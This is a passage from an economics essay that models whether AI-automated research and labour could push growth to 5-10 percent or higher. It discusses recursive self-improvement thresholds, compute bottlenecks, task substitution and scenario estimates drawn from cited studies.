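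In another automated laboratory, PoLARIS, robots ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a material brighter, and the system used each result to choose the next recipe, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* reports that researchers can do 5 to 10 times as many experiments with a robot at the laboratory as by hand.

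These gains are large for individual tasks but smaller for a whole project. If laboratory work took a third of the budget and became 3.2 times as productive, the project would go about 1.4 times as fast. A tenfold gain in laboratory productivity would make it 1.7 times as fast.

The robots are also less general than readers might assume from the headline numbers. PNNL's robot could fully carry out only two of the five experiments that its developers used to test the AI, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and its robots tested some of them, but people still did some of the handling, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*.

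Other physical work is even harder to hand over to AI. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists about using AI in such work. One implants sensors in the brains of rodents, where a mistake would do too much damage. Another had to improvise repairs to equipment at a remote volcano.

Robots, simulation and AI together would change s, because machines would account for more of the research budget. Each further improvement in the machines would then be worth more. *Economic Impacts of AI Augmented R&D* (2023) estimates that widely adopting deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, could nearly double US productivity growth for this reason. That would bring growth to almost 4 percent if it started at 2 percent.

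### Fast and slow industries

Software, finance, telecommunications and online services depend heavily on computing and mathematics, so their productivity could benefit early. Medicine, farming, energy, aviation and manufacturing depend more on physical tests, such as growing a new crop for a season or measuring how a battery ages.

Restaurants, schools, care homes and builders have seen much less technical progress. Benjamin Jones thinks AI may suit some services better than earlier machines did, because much of the work in law, medical diagnosis and administration is mental.

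He describes a double bottleneck, in which slow research tasks limit progress within each industry and slow industries limit growth in the whole economy. The second limit arises because people spend a shrinking share of their income on things that get cheaper. If AI raised productivity growth to 20 percent a year in industries that make up half the economy and left it at 2 percent in the rest, total growth would start at 11 percent. With σ between the two halves also at 0.5, it would fall to about 7.5 percent after ten years and about 4 percent after 25, even with productivity in the fast industries still growing at 20 percent a year.

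Benjamin Jones therefore doubts that AI will make the whole economy grow ten times as fast. He considers a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5 times much more feasible, which would raise growth from 2 percent to between 2.4 and 3 percent.

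## Could automated research speed itself up?

Benjamin Jones takes the quality of AI as given in his estimates. But better AI could help build still better AI, which could then take over more of the slow tasks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop, now usually called recursive self-improvement, and named its result an "intelligence explosion". Whether an explosion would happen depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, though Good thought it would follow "unquestionably" once machines could design better machines.

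### The simplest loop

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work the same chips can do with it. If a fixed team of people improves the software, then in suitable units

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Here β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and equals 1−φ in the idea production function. Dividing by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β). As the software improves, the growth rate falls if β is above zero, holds steady if β is zero, and rises if β is below zero. Bloom and colleagues' results put β above zero, so the growth rate should fall if the team stays fixed.

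Now suppose the software does the research. On the same chips, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so research input rises in proportion to S:

dS/dt = S × S^(1−β) = S^(2−β)

The growth rate is now S^(1−β), so growth speeds up as software improves if β is below 1, where before β had to be below 0. The table shows how long each doubling of software quality takes if the first takes a year.

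| β | Returns to research (1/β) | Months for the first four doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | fades |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | holds steady |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | explodes |

If extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the returns to research are λ/β, which is γ again. Fully automated software research therefore speeds up if γ for software is above 1.

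In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, so the formula must stop applying before then. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect any acceleration to be the steep part of an S-curve that flattens as the technology nears its physical limits.

The formula also assumes that each improvement feeds back instantly, but a developer first has to train a new model, which can take three months or more. Ord shows that growth can become infinite only if the time for each cycle of improvement shrinks towards zero. With a minimum cycle time, growth can still be faster than exponential.

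### A loop through the whole economy

Better software is only one way to get more work out of AI. The economy can also design better chips or buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these possibilities in one model. Software research, chip research and general research all make one another more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if

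f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

- **f_Y** is the share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services.
- **f_S**, **f_H** and **f_A** are the shares of tasks that AI does in software research, chip (hardware) research and all other research.
- **β_S**, **β_H** and **β_A** measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in each kind of research.
- **α** is capital's share of income, so 1−α is labour's share.

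To see where the terms come from, suppose the amount of work AI can do rises by 1 percent. Research input in software then rises by f_S percent, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S percent better. Chips likewise get f_H/β_H percent better. Output rises by f_Y percent because AI does some of the work of production. New ideas raise it by another f_A/((1−α)β_A) percent, and dividing by 1−α accounts for the extra capital that a more productive economy builds up. The number of chips bought rises in proportion to output. Better software, better chips and more chips all increase the work AI can do. If the four terms add up to more than 1 percent, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

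Take β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of two-thirds. The last two values of β correspond to Bloom and colleagues' results for chips and for the whole economy. If AI does the same share f of the tasks everywhere, the sum is

f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48) = 7.48f

This is above 1 once f exceeds about 13 percent. If AI works only in software and chip research, the sum is 6f and the threshold is about 17 percent. With no automation elsewhere, however, f_Y and f_A are zero, so the explosion in computing would leave all other output unchanged.

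In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. With the values above, the sum is 0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.02, or about 1.3. Software research contributes exactly 1, which alone would keep growth steady, and the modest automation elsewhere raises the sum enough to cause an explosion. With that 5 percent automation elsewhere, the sum passes 1 once AI does about 68 percent of software research, so an explosion wouldn't require full automation. But the six-year figure assumes full automation of software research, and AI can't do every task in that field yet.

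### How sensitive is the threshold?

Chips contribute 5 of the 7.48 in the sum, so the low thresholds depend mostly on chip research. The figure of 5 comes from decades in which chip makers could keep shrinking transistors, and its calculation attributes all of the progress to researchers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill lower a similar figure to about 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to chip research. They then double it because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models, and reduce the result to about 4 because easy improvements are running out. Some experts think today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, which would lower the figure further.

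| Returns to software research | Returns to chip research | Automation needed everywhere | Automation needed in software and chip research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13% | 17% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 14% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 11% | 13% |
| 1 | 3 | 18% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 29% | 50% |

The returns to software research hardly change these thresholds. Those returns matter far more if AI takes over software research long before chip research, as seems likely, because software progress then has to sustain itself with little help from automated chip research.

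Software also has a faster feedback loop, because developers can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips may require new factories that take years to build. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at roughly 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip research alone and 80 percent for chip production alone, with robots building the factories. They put it at about 90 percent for all three together. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

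### The returns to software research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of the returns to software research and adds one based on the cost of running AI models.

| Kind of software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
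| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, returns between 1.2 and 1.9 would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it. With returns below 1, progress would gradually slow down.

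The data behind these estimates are poor. Some studies measure research input by counting papers, and others count only the staff and computing power of the leading labs. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that both methods miss useful work done elsewhere. If outside research contributed a growing share of progress, these estimates would overstate the returns to the labs' own research.

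Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI helps the people building the next model. They measure AI capability with Epoch's index of benchmark scores. By their rough calculation, AI progress would keep speeding itself up if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the company's February 2025 model, which came out when the benefits of AI for engineers were still unclear. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point. But the gain per point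 seems to be rising, because a model that can finish a whole task helps researchers much more than one that can only complete a line of code.

The economy-wide condition also suggests that the loop is still too weak. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If we use 26 percent as f_S, software research contributes 0.26 to the sum. If the returns for chips are 5 and nothing is automated outside software and chips, AI would also have to do about 15 percent of chip research for growth to become explosive. But supervised work isn't quite the same as full automation, so 0.26 is probably too high.

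### If tasks can't replace one another

The explosion condition assumes that the automation shares are fixed and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. More work on the automated tasks then always helps, even if nobody does more of the others.

Setting σ at 1 is generous to AI. The estimates of computing power and prices given earlier imply that the amount of work AI systems can do has been growing around 24-fold a year. At that rate, with σ at 1, an AI that did 5 percent of the tasks in the economy would raise total labour input by 17 percent a year (24^0.05 = 1.17), even if it took over no new tasks.

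If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people become bottlenecks, and the loop stops unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli calculates how fast that would have to be for software research. The more strongly tasks depend on one another, the faster the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink. At the recent pace of growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year, the requirement is:

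| σ between research tasks | Required yearly fall in the share left to people |
|---|---|
| 0.61 (central value) | 28% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0 (no substitution at all) | 58% |

To estimate the actual pace, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, with slightly less than half of the growth coming from better software and the rest from more computing power. If research tasks vary in length the way METR's do, each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work still left to people. On these figures, better software alone reduces the share left to people by nearly 70 percent a year, which is fast enough for every row of the table.

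However, the calculation relies on only 96 tasks, which have clear goals and results that METR can score. If very long projects make up more of research, as at the pessimistic end of Tadepalli's range, the share left to people falls by about 37 percent a year. That would still be enough if σ is 0.5, but not if it is near zero. The model also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. A short task that needs good judgement may be harder to automate than a long, routine one.

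For automated research to speed itself up, AI has to take over more tasks and also keep needing less computing power to run, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work. Progress in reducing that computing power looks weaker. The returns of 1.07 in the table of software estimates measure this progress and are barely above the threshold. When Tadepalli simulated the model with many plausible combinations of values, software progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of them. The ranges for the inputs are partly guesswork, so this isn't a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion. In 80 percent of the simulations, the computing power needed to run AI limited progress more than the range of tasks it could do.

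### Is there enough computing power for experiments?

AI labs use their chips both to run AI researchers and to test ideas. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it doesn't necessarily let them run more large experiments. This limit may be the strongest objection to an explosion driven by software alone, and Tadepalli's model doesn't include it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on how well thinking can substitute for computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is above 1, the earlier test still applies, and returns to software research above 1 are enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit progress however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require old ideas to make new ones so much easier to find that even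 a fixed team of people would keep accelerating, which is implausible.

They estimated σ from the choices of four AI labs between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs used far more of it per employee, which suggests that they could easily substitute one for the other. Measured this way, σ is about 2.6. But the largest models also grew, so a nearly full-size test needed more computing power. The cost of such a test rose faster than wages, yet the labs spent a growing share of their money on computing. If progress depends on the number of nearly full-size tests, σ is about zero.

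The data can't show which reading is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

A lot therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But this is a one-time gain, and as models grew, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from tests at ever smaller fractions of full size. Some improvements may also work only at large scale. One study of how models learn from text estimated that efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year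 for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

In the middle case, σ is 1. Ho and Whitfill put computing power at about two-thirds of research input and thinking at one-third. Only the thinking grows with the loop, so the returns to software research would have to be above 3, instead of above 1, for research to speed itself up. None of the central estimates is that high.

A shortage of computing power could prevent an explosion but still allow a big speed-up. With σ at about 0.83, unlimited brilliant AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast on today's chips, according to the Forethought research note *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on thinking and computing power, the limit would be only twice as fast. The labs also keep buying chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, software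 progress would depend on how quickly the economy can make and pay for more computing power, a slower feedback loop that could still speed up progress.

### What this means for growth of 5 to 10 percent

If the loop is above the threshold, growth passes through the 5 to 10 percent range without settling there. Suppose that each time output doubled, its growth rate doubled too. Growth would take 30 years to rise from 2 to 5 percent and another 10 to reach 10 percent. After 10 more years, it would become infinite in this model. A stronger loop would shorten all three stages in proportion, so if the whole process took six years, growth would be between 5 and 10 percent for just over a year.

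A loop below the threshold amplifies gains that come from outside it. If the terms in the explosion condition add up to 0.6, a 10 percent increase in AI's capacity leads to a further 6 percent, then 3.6 percent, and so on, for a total of about 25 percent. This is a level effect, meaning that it raises capacity without permanently raising its growth rate. Growth can stay higher only if something outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers, keeps growing. Even then, growth would stay at 5 or 10 percent only by luck, because further automation would keep pushing the sum towards the threshold of 1.

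Growth might also settle between 5 and 10 percent a year if adding researchers can speed up research only so much. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that only so many researchers can usefully work in parallel at any given time. Engineers have to test one change before they can build on it, so no number of them could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Better tools, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise this limit. If the tools improve quickly, research can still accelerate explosively. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research could raise the growth rate once and leave it there. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, so nobody can tell whether the new growth rate would be 3, 7 or 20 percent.

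The loop could also work in short bursts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of AI research than at others, and some parts have little room for improvement. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Once AI has made the improvements it is good at, progress slows until it learns to make the others.

Even a lasting explosion in AI research might add little to output at first if AI became extremely good at improving software but not at the work the rest of the economy needs. AI raises output only through f_Y, the work it does in production, and f_A, its contribution to research outside computing. Both are 5 percent in the six-year simulation. With the values of β used here, about two-thirds of the resulting gain in output comes from AI doing existing work and a third from new ideas.

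## Would faster growth come from new ideas or from automating existing work?

Growth counts as ideas-driven here if it comes from ideas that AI helps to find, and as automation if it comes from AI and robots doing work that people do now. If AI designs a better battery, for example, every battery maker can use the design. If it reviews contracts that lawyers used to review, nobody learns anything new about contracts, but the economy can get more of them reviewed by installing chips instead of training lawyers. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because the software that reviews contracts is itself an idea.

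### A workforce that can be built

Diminishing returns limit growth from capital in Solow's model, but not if machines can do everything workers do. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, output is

Y = aK + bL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and a and b are what a unit of each produces in a year. An extra machine now adds the same amount however many there already are. Machines can also build more machines. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a share d of its machines wears out each year, growth approaches sa − d.

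Suppose machines could run without workers, the economy invested 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wore out each year. If each dollar's worth of machines produced 50 cents of output a year, growth would approach 5 percent. At 75 cents, it would approach 10 percent. This growth would come from adding machines and would require no new ideas. But the United States now produces only about 29 cents of GDP per dollar of capital, and it needs workers to do so. The machines would therefore have to be more productive than today's equipment as well as able to run without people.

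New ideas would raise growth further. If they increased the yearly output from each dollar of machines by 2 percent a year, starting at 50 cents, growth would pass 7 percent after ten years and 11 percent after 25. Nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of machines.

Robots wouldn't have to get cheaper for this to happen. In another version of the model, with capital earning a third of income, firms start buying robots once equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot that can replace one worker. If such a robot cost $1 million, firms would start buying once equipment per worker passed $500,000. An economy that keeps growing will eventually reach that point, provided somebody can build the robot.

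Land and other natural resources could still slow growth, because nobody can build more of them. They now account for less than 5 percent of income. If their share were 5 percent and machines could do all the work, each point of TFP growth would support 20 points of output growth, instead of about 1.5 today. TFP growth of 1.3 percent would then mean output growth of 26 percent. For growth to settle between 5 and 10 percent at that rate of TFP growth, the resource share would have to be between 13 and 26 percent. In this case growth does depend on ideas, because without them output levels off as more machines share the same land.

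Automation can also sustain growth before every task is automated. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 and capital is plentiful, output per person eventually quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. That share would have to halve about every 28 years for 5 percent annual growth, and about every 14 years for 10 percent.

### Automating only research

Automating research alone has a less certain effect. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can replace researchers but production still needs people. They set the returns to research at about a third, close to the 0.35 used earlier. A 1 percent rise in ideas makes the economy 1 percent richer, so it can buy 1 percent more research machines, which eventually raise the stock of ideas by another third of a percent, and so on, for a total of 1.5 percent. Long-run growth would rise from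 a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year if the population grew by 1 percent a year.

Growth could surge temporarily before that. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Much higher returns to research, like those seen in computer chips, could even make growth explosive. But the effect of adding researchers depends on those returns and on how well researchers can work in parallel, whereas automating production raises growth under almost any standard assumptions.

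The surge in growth could become permanent if the new researchers worked out how to automate everything else. Jones and Tonetti find that new ideas and automation have depended on each other in the past as well. Automation raised growth mainly because it moved tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast, and machines improved because people kept finding better ways to build them.

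### How fast could automation raise growth?

*GATE* (2025) describes a model of the world economy that Epoch AI built to study the automation route. In the model, companies invest in chips and AI research, and better AI can do more tasks. Each AI system adds to the labour force, so the economy can accumulate labour much as it accumulates capital. The model holds total factor productivity outside AI constant, so its growth results leave out gains from inventions such as better batteries or medicines.

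Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These results assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of about 0.6, so the tasks left to people do hold the economy back.

Growth can be so fast because a large one-time gain arrives within a few years. If AI labour were unlimited in 30 percent of tasks and everyone moved to the other 70 percent, the model's total labour input would rise about 2.5-fold and then level off. Growth could stay high only if AI kept taking over more tasks.

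The default settings also produce growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely, while the IMF expects 3.4 percent. The figure is so high partly because the optimal AI investment for 2025 in the model is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Investing that much could be worthwhile if AI were about to take over work that the world pays about $50 trillion a year for, but actual investment was far smaller.

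They then assumed that investors were unsure how far automation would go, that AI developers captured only part of the benefits of their research, and that displaced workers couldn't move to other tasks. These assumptions slowed growth, but it still reached 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. The model leaves out slow adoption and the difficulty of building robots, which would lower growth, and new ideas in the rest of the economy, which would raise it.

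### The low estimates

Economists who expect small gains usually do a much simpler calculation. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses Hulten's theorem, by which a cost saving on a task raises total productivity in proportion to the task's share of the economy. According to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Acemoglu expects AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. If those tasks become about 14 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 0.66 percent fewer resources.

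Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.66 percent over ten years, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the total rise in GDP at 1.1 to 1.6 percent. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may do worse at tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

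Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, reply with two estimates. Based on past technological revolutions, they expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also apply Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence on how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves, and get about 0.7 points a year, ten times his figure.

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* applies the same approach industry by industry and estimates gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for countries such as the United States and Britain, depending on how fast firms adopt AI. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that the approach gives 0.7 to 1.8 points when used with Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. Even 1.8 points on top of 2 percent would leave growth below 4 percent. But all of these estimates cover mostly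 AI's effect on existing work, so we can learn little from them about what AI-generated ideas could add.

### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues include both new ideas and automation in one model of the US economy. They describe three scenarios, without saying how likely each is. The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI can do, how much of that work firms use it for, and how much more productive it makes that work. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and that firms used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work.

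| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
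| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and its TFP gain comes from much the same formula. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by far more than TFP because automation makes it worthwhile to build more data centres and other equipment. This extra capital accounts for about 5 of the 8.3 points.

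The GDP gain depends on how readily investors supply capital. In the extreme scenario, the gain is 32 percent. It would fall to 21 percent if investors responded much less to higher returns, and rise to 43 percent if they supplied any amount of capital at today's rate of return.

In the extreme scenario, unemployment would reach 12 percent. Wages in office and professional jobs would be 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs would be a third higher. Labour's share of income would fall from 60 to 45 percent, so total labour income would be almost the same as without AI, and nearly all of the extra GDP would go to the owners of capital.

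Growth in the substantial scenario is already within the range of 5 to 10 percent, but very little of the increase comes from new ideas. Faster growth in the stock of ideas accounts for only 0.09 of the 3.4 percentage points that AI adds to GDP growth. In the extreme scenario, ideas account for 0.35 of the 13.4 points AI adds, so their share is below 3 percent in both scenarios.

Statistics on total factor productivity (TFP) wouldn't be enough to tell whether faster growth came from new ideas or from automating existing work. By the end of the extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3 percent a year, while the stock of ideas grows by only 2 percent. When AI does an existing task more cheaply, that counts as TFP growth even if AI hasn't discovered anything.

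### Why do ideas add so little by 2030?

In this model, AI raises research input only in line with GDP. Even in the extreme scenario, this speeds up the growth of ideas by at most about a third, from 1.67 percent a year to a little over 2 percent. Most of the extra GDP also arrives after 2027, so the additional research has hardly any time to add to the stock of ideas.

Korinek and colleagues call these figures a likely lower bound because the scenarios fix in advance how fast AI improves. New ideas in the scenarios therefore can't speed up automation, which rules out the feedback that could make growth explosive. Growth could also be higher because firms and governments might give AI to researchers first, or spend a larger share of GDP on research once it became more productive.

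### Is research the best use of AI?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect automating ordinary work to add more to economic growth than automating research and development (R&D). They disagree with AI companies, which often present scientific discovery as the main benefit of their technology. They accept, though, that automating R&D alone could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

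Their main evidence is that R&D has contributed little to past growth. US output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Privately funded R&D accounted for around 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that public R&D added about as much, bringing the total to roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from more capital per worker, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so AI could take over far more work outside R&D than within it.

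The one-fifth figure understates the role of ideas. Firms invest more when better technology makes investment profitable, so some growth in capital results from new ideas. Fernald and Jones account for this and attribute about four-fifths of growth in output per hour to ideas, though they assume that all growth not due to schooling comes from research. Better management is also an idea in Romer's sense, even if no laboratory produced it. Erdil and Barnett make a good case that formal R&D isn't the only source of growth, but their case that ideas matter little is weaker.

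They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Of the five most important tasks, it was enough for one. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, so they expect widespread automation to come before fully automated research.

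That order seems likely for medicine. It is less certain for mathematics and software, where AI already does difficult research without needing robots. Research in these fields could therefore speed up well before robots transform the rest of the economy.

### Five years and thirty years

How much ideas add to growth depends on how much AI raises research input and how long the new ideas have to accumulate. Suppose AI raises research input steadily over five years to a multiple of what it would otherwise have been, then keeps it at that multiple. If returns to research are 0.35, researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and growth without AI is 2 percent, ideas add the following to annual growth.

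| Research input compared with no AI | Added growth, average over 5 years | Added growth, average over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 times | 4 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 times | 13 points | 5.1 points |

Over five years, most of any rise to 5 percent would probably come from automation. The 1.7 in the top row is the gain implied by the survey of OpenAI's researchers. If AI helped all research that much, new ideas would account for about a fifth of the 3 extra points, and only if firms used every idea immediately. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, ideas account for less than 3 percent of the extra growth. A tenfold increase in research could in theory account for all 3 points, but many of the resulting drugs and materials would still be in testing after five years.

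Over thirty years, ideas have time to accumulate, but estimates of how much automation would add vary widely. In Jones's calculation above, automating all cognitive work raises GDP by 19 percent, or about 0.6 percentage points a year over that period. The task formula gives the same figure if σ is 0.2 and everyone stays in the same job.

Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 and let people and capital move to the remaining work. Suppose AI did all cognitive work, with the productivity gain of the extreme scenario. If their equations still held, output per worker would eventually be about four times as high as without AI. Spread over thirty years, that would add about 4.7 percentage points to annual growth. This calculation extends the model far beyond 2030 and assumes that every displaced office worker finds a physical job.

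If research input also rose tenfold, growth would average about 5 percent a year with the low figure for automation and about 9 percent with the high one. Ideas would account for four-fifths of the increase in the low case and a third in the high case. If robots could also do the physical work, growth could go well above 10 percent, and most of it could come from building more machines.

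## How far do the tasks that machines cannot do hold back the economy?

Automating all cognitive work might make the economy about a fifth larger or more than triple its size. The estimate depends mostly on what economists assume about the work left to people. If that work is essential and improves slowly, it limits total output however well machines do the rest, so new ideas that only improve the machines add little.

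### Why spending shifts to the slow tasks

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, even though the rest of the shuttle worked. The accident helped inspire a theory of economic development by Kremer, who also studied population growth, according to Conversable Economist.

Slow tasks usually take up a growing share of the cost and rarely destroy the whole product like that. In the restaurant example from the first section, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, cooking and service each start with half of the spending. If the kitchen becomes ten times as productive, output rises to 1.8 times its old level, and cooking's share of spending falls to 9 percent, leaving 91 percent for service. Doubling the kitchen's productivity would have raised output by a third at the start, but now it would add less than 5 percent.

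Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but the players will find other work unless their wages keep up with wages elsewhere. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. As people spend more of their income on such services, growth in the whole economy slows towards the rate at which the services improve.

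The same has happened with computers. They are now everywhere, but Jones and Tonetti show that the share of income going to computers in US private business rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing power fell faster than businesses found new uses for it, as we would expect if σ is below 1.

### Doing part of the work infinitely well

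Suppose machines could do an unlimited amount of some tasks for free. Let s be the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks, and X the amount of them that gets done, with today's amount set at 1. Output compared with today is

Y = (sX^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as X grows. That leaves

Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

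When σ is 0.5, the last exponent is 1, so unlimited free work on tasks that make up a tenth of GDP would multiply output by 1/0.9, a gain of 11 percent. The table shows the gain for other cases.

| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
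| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer. For cognitive work, the gain could be modest or enormous, depending on σ. Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent with σ at 0.3, but the formula gives closer to 19. Jones's 19 percent estimate in the first section corresponds to half of GDP with σ at 0.2.

These are one-time gains, and they exclude any discoveries the machines make and anything else the displaced workers go on to produce. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and half of that is for cognitive work. If all the displaced workers moved to physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the physical workforce would double. The gain from automating cognitive work would then rise from 19 to about 48 percent with σ at 0.3, and from 50 to 100 percent with σ at 0.5. Spread over twenty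 years, a gain of 48 percent would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth.

### How much growth came from past automation?

In practice, machines have taken over more and more tasks, such as threshing grain, operating lifts and painting cars. Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of US growth since 1950 depended on this.

In their framework, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) therefore has two parts:

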